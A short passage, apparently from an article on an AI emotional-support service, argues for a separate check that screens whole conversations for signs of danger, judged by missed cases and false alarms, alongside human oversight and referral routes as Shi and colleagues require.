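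A support service therefore needs a separate check that reads each message for signs of danger before the model picks a strategy, and a clear route to human help. Shi and colleagues say that any deployment of their system must include human oversight and a way to refer people elsewhere. The check should be judged by how many people at risk it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. It also has to consider the whole conversation, since signs of danger may become clear only over many messages.
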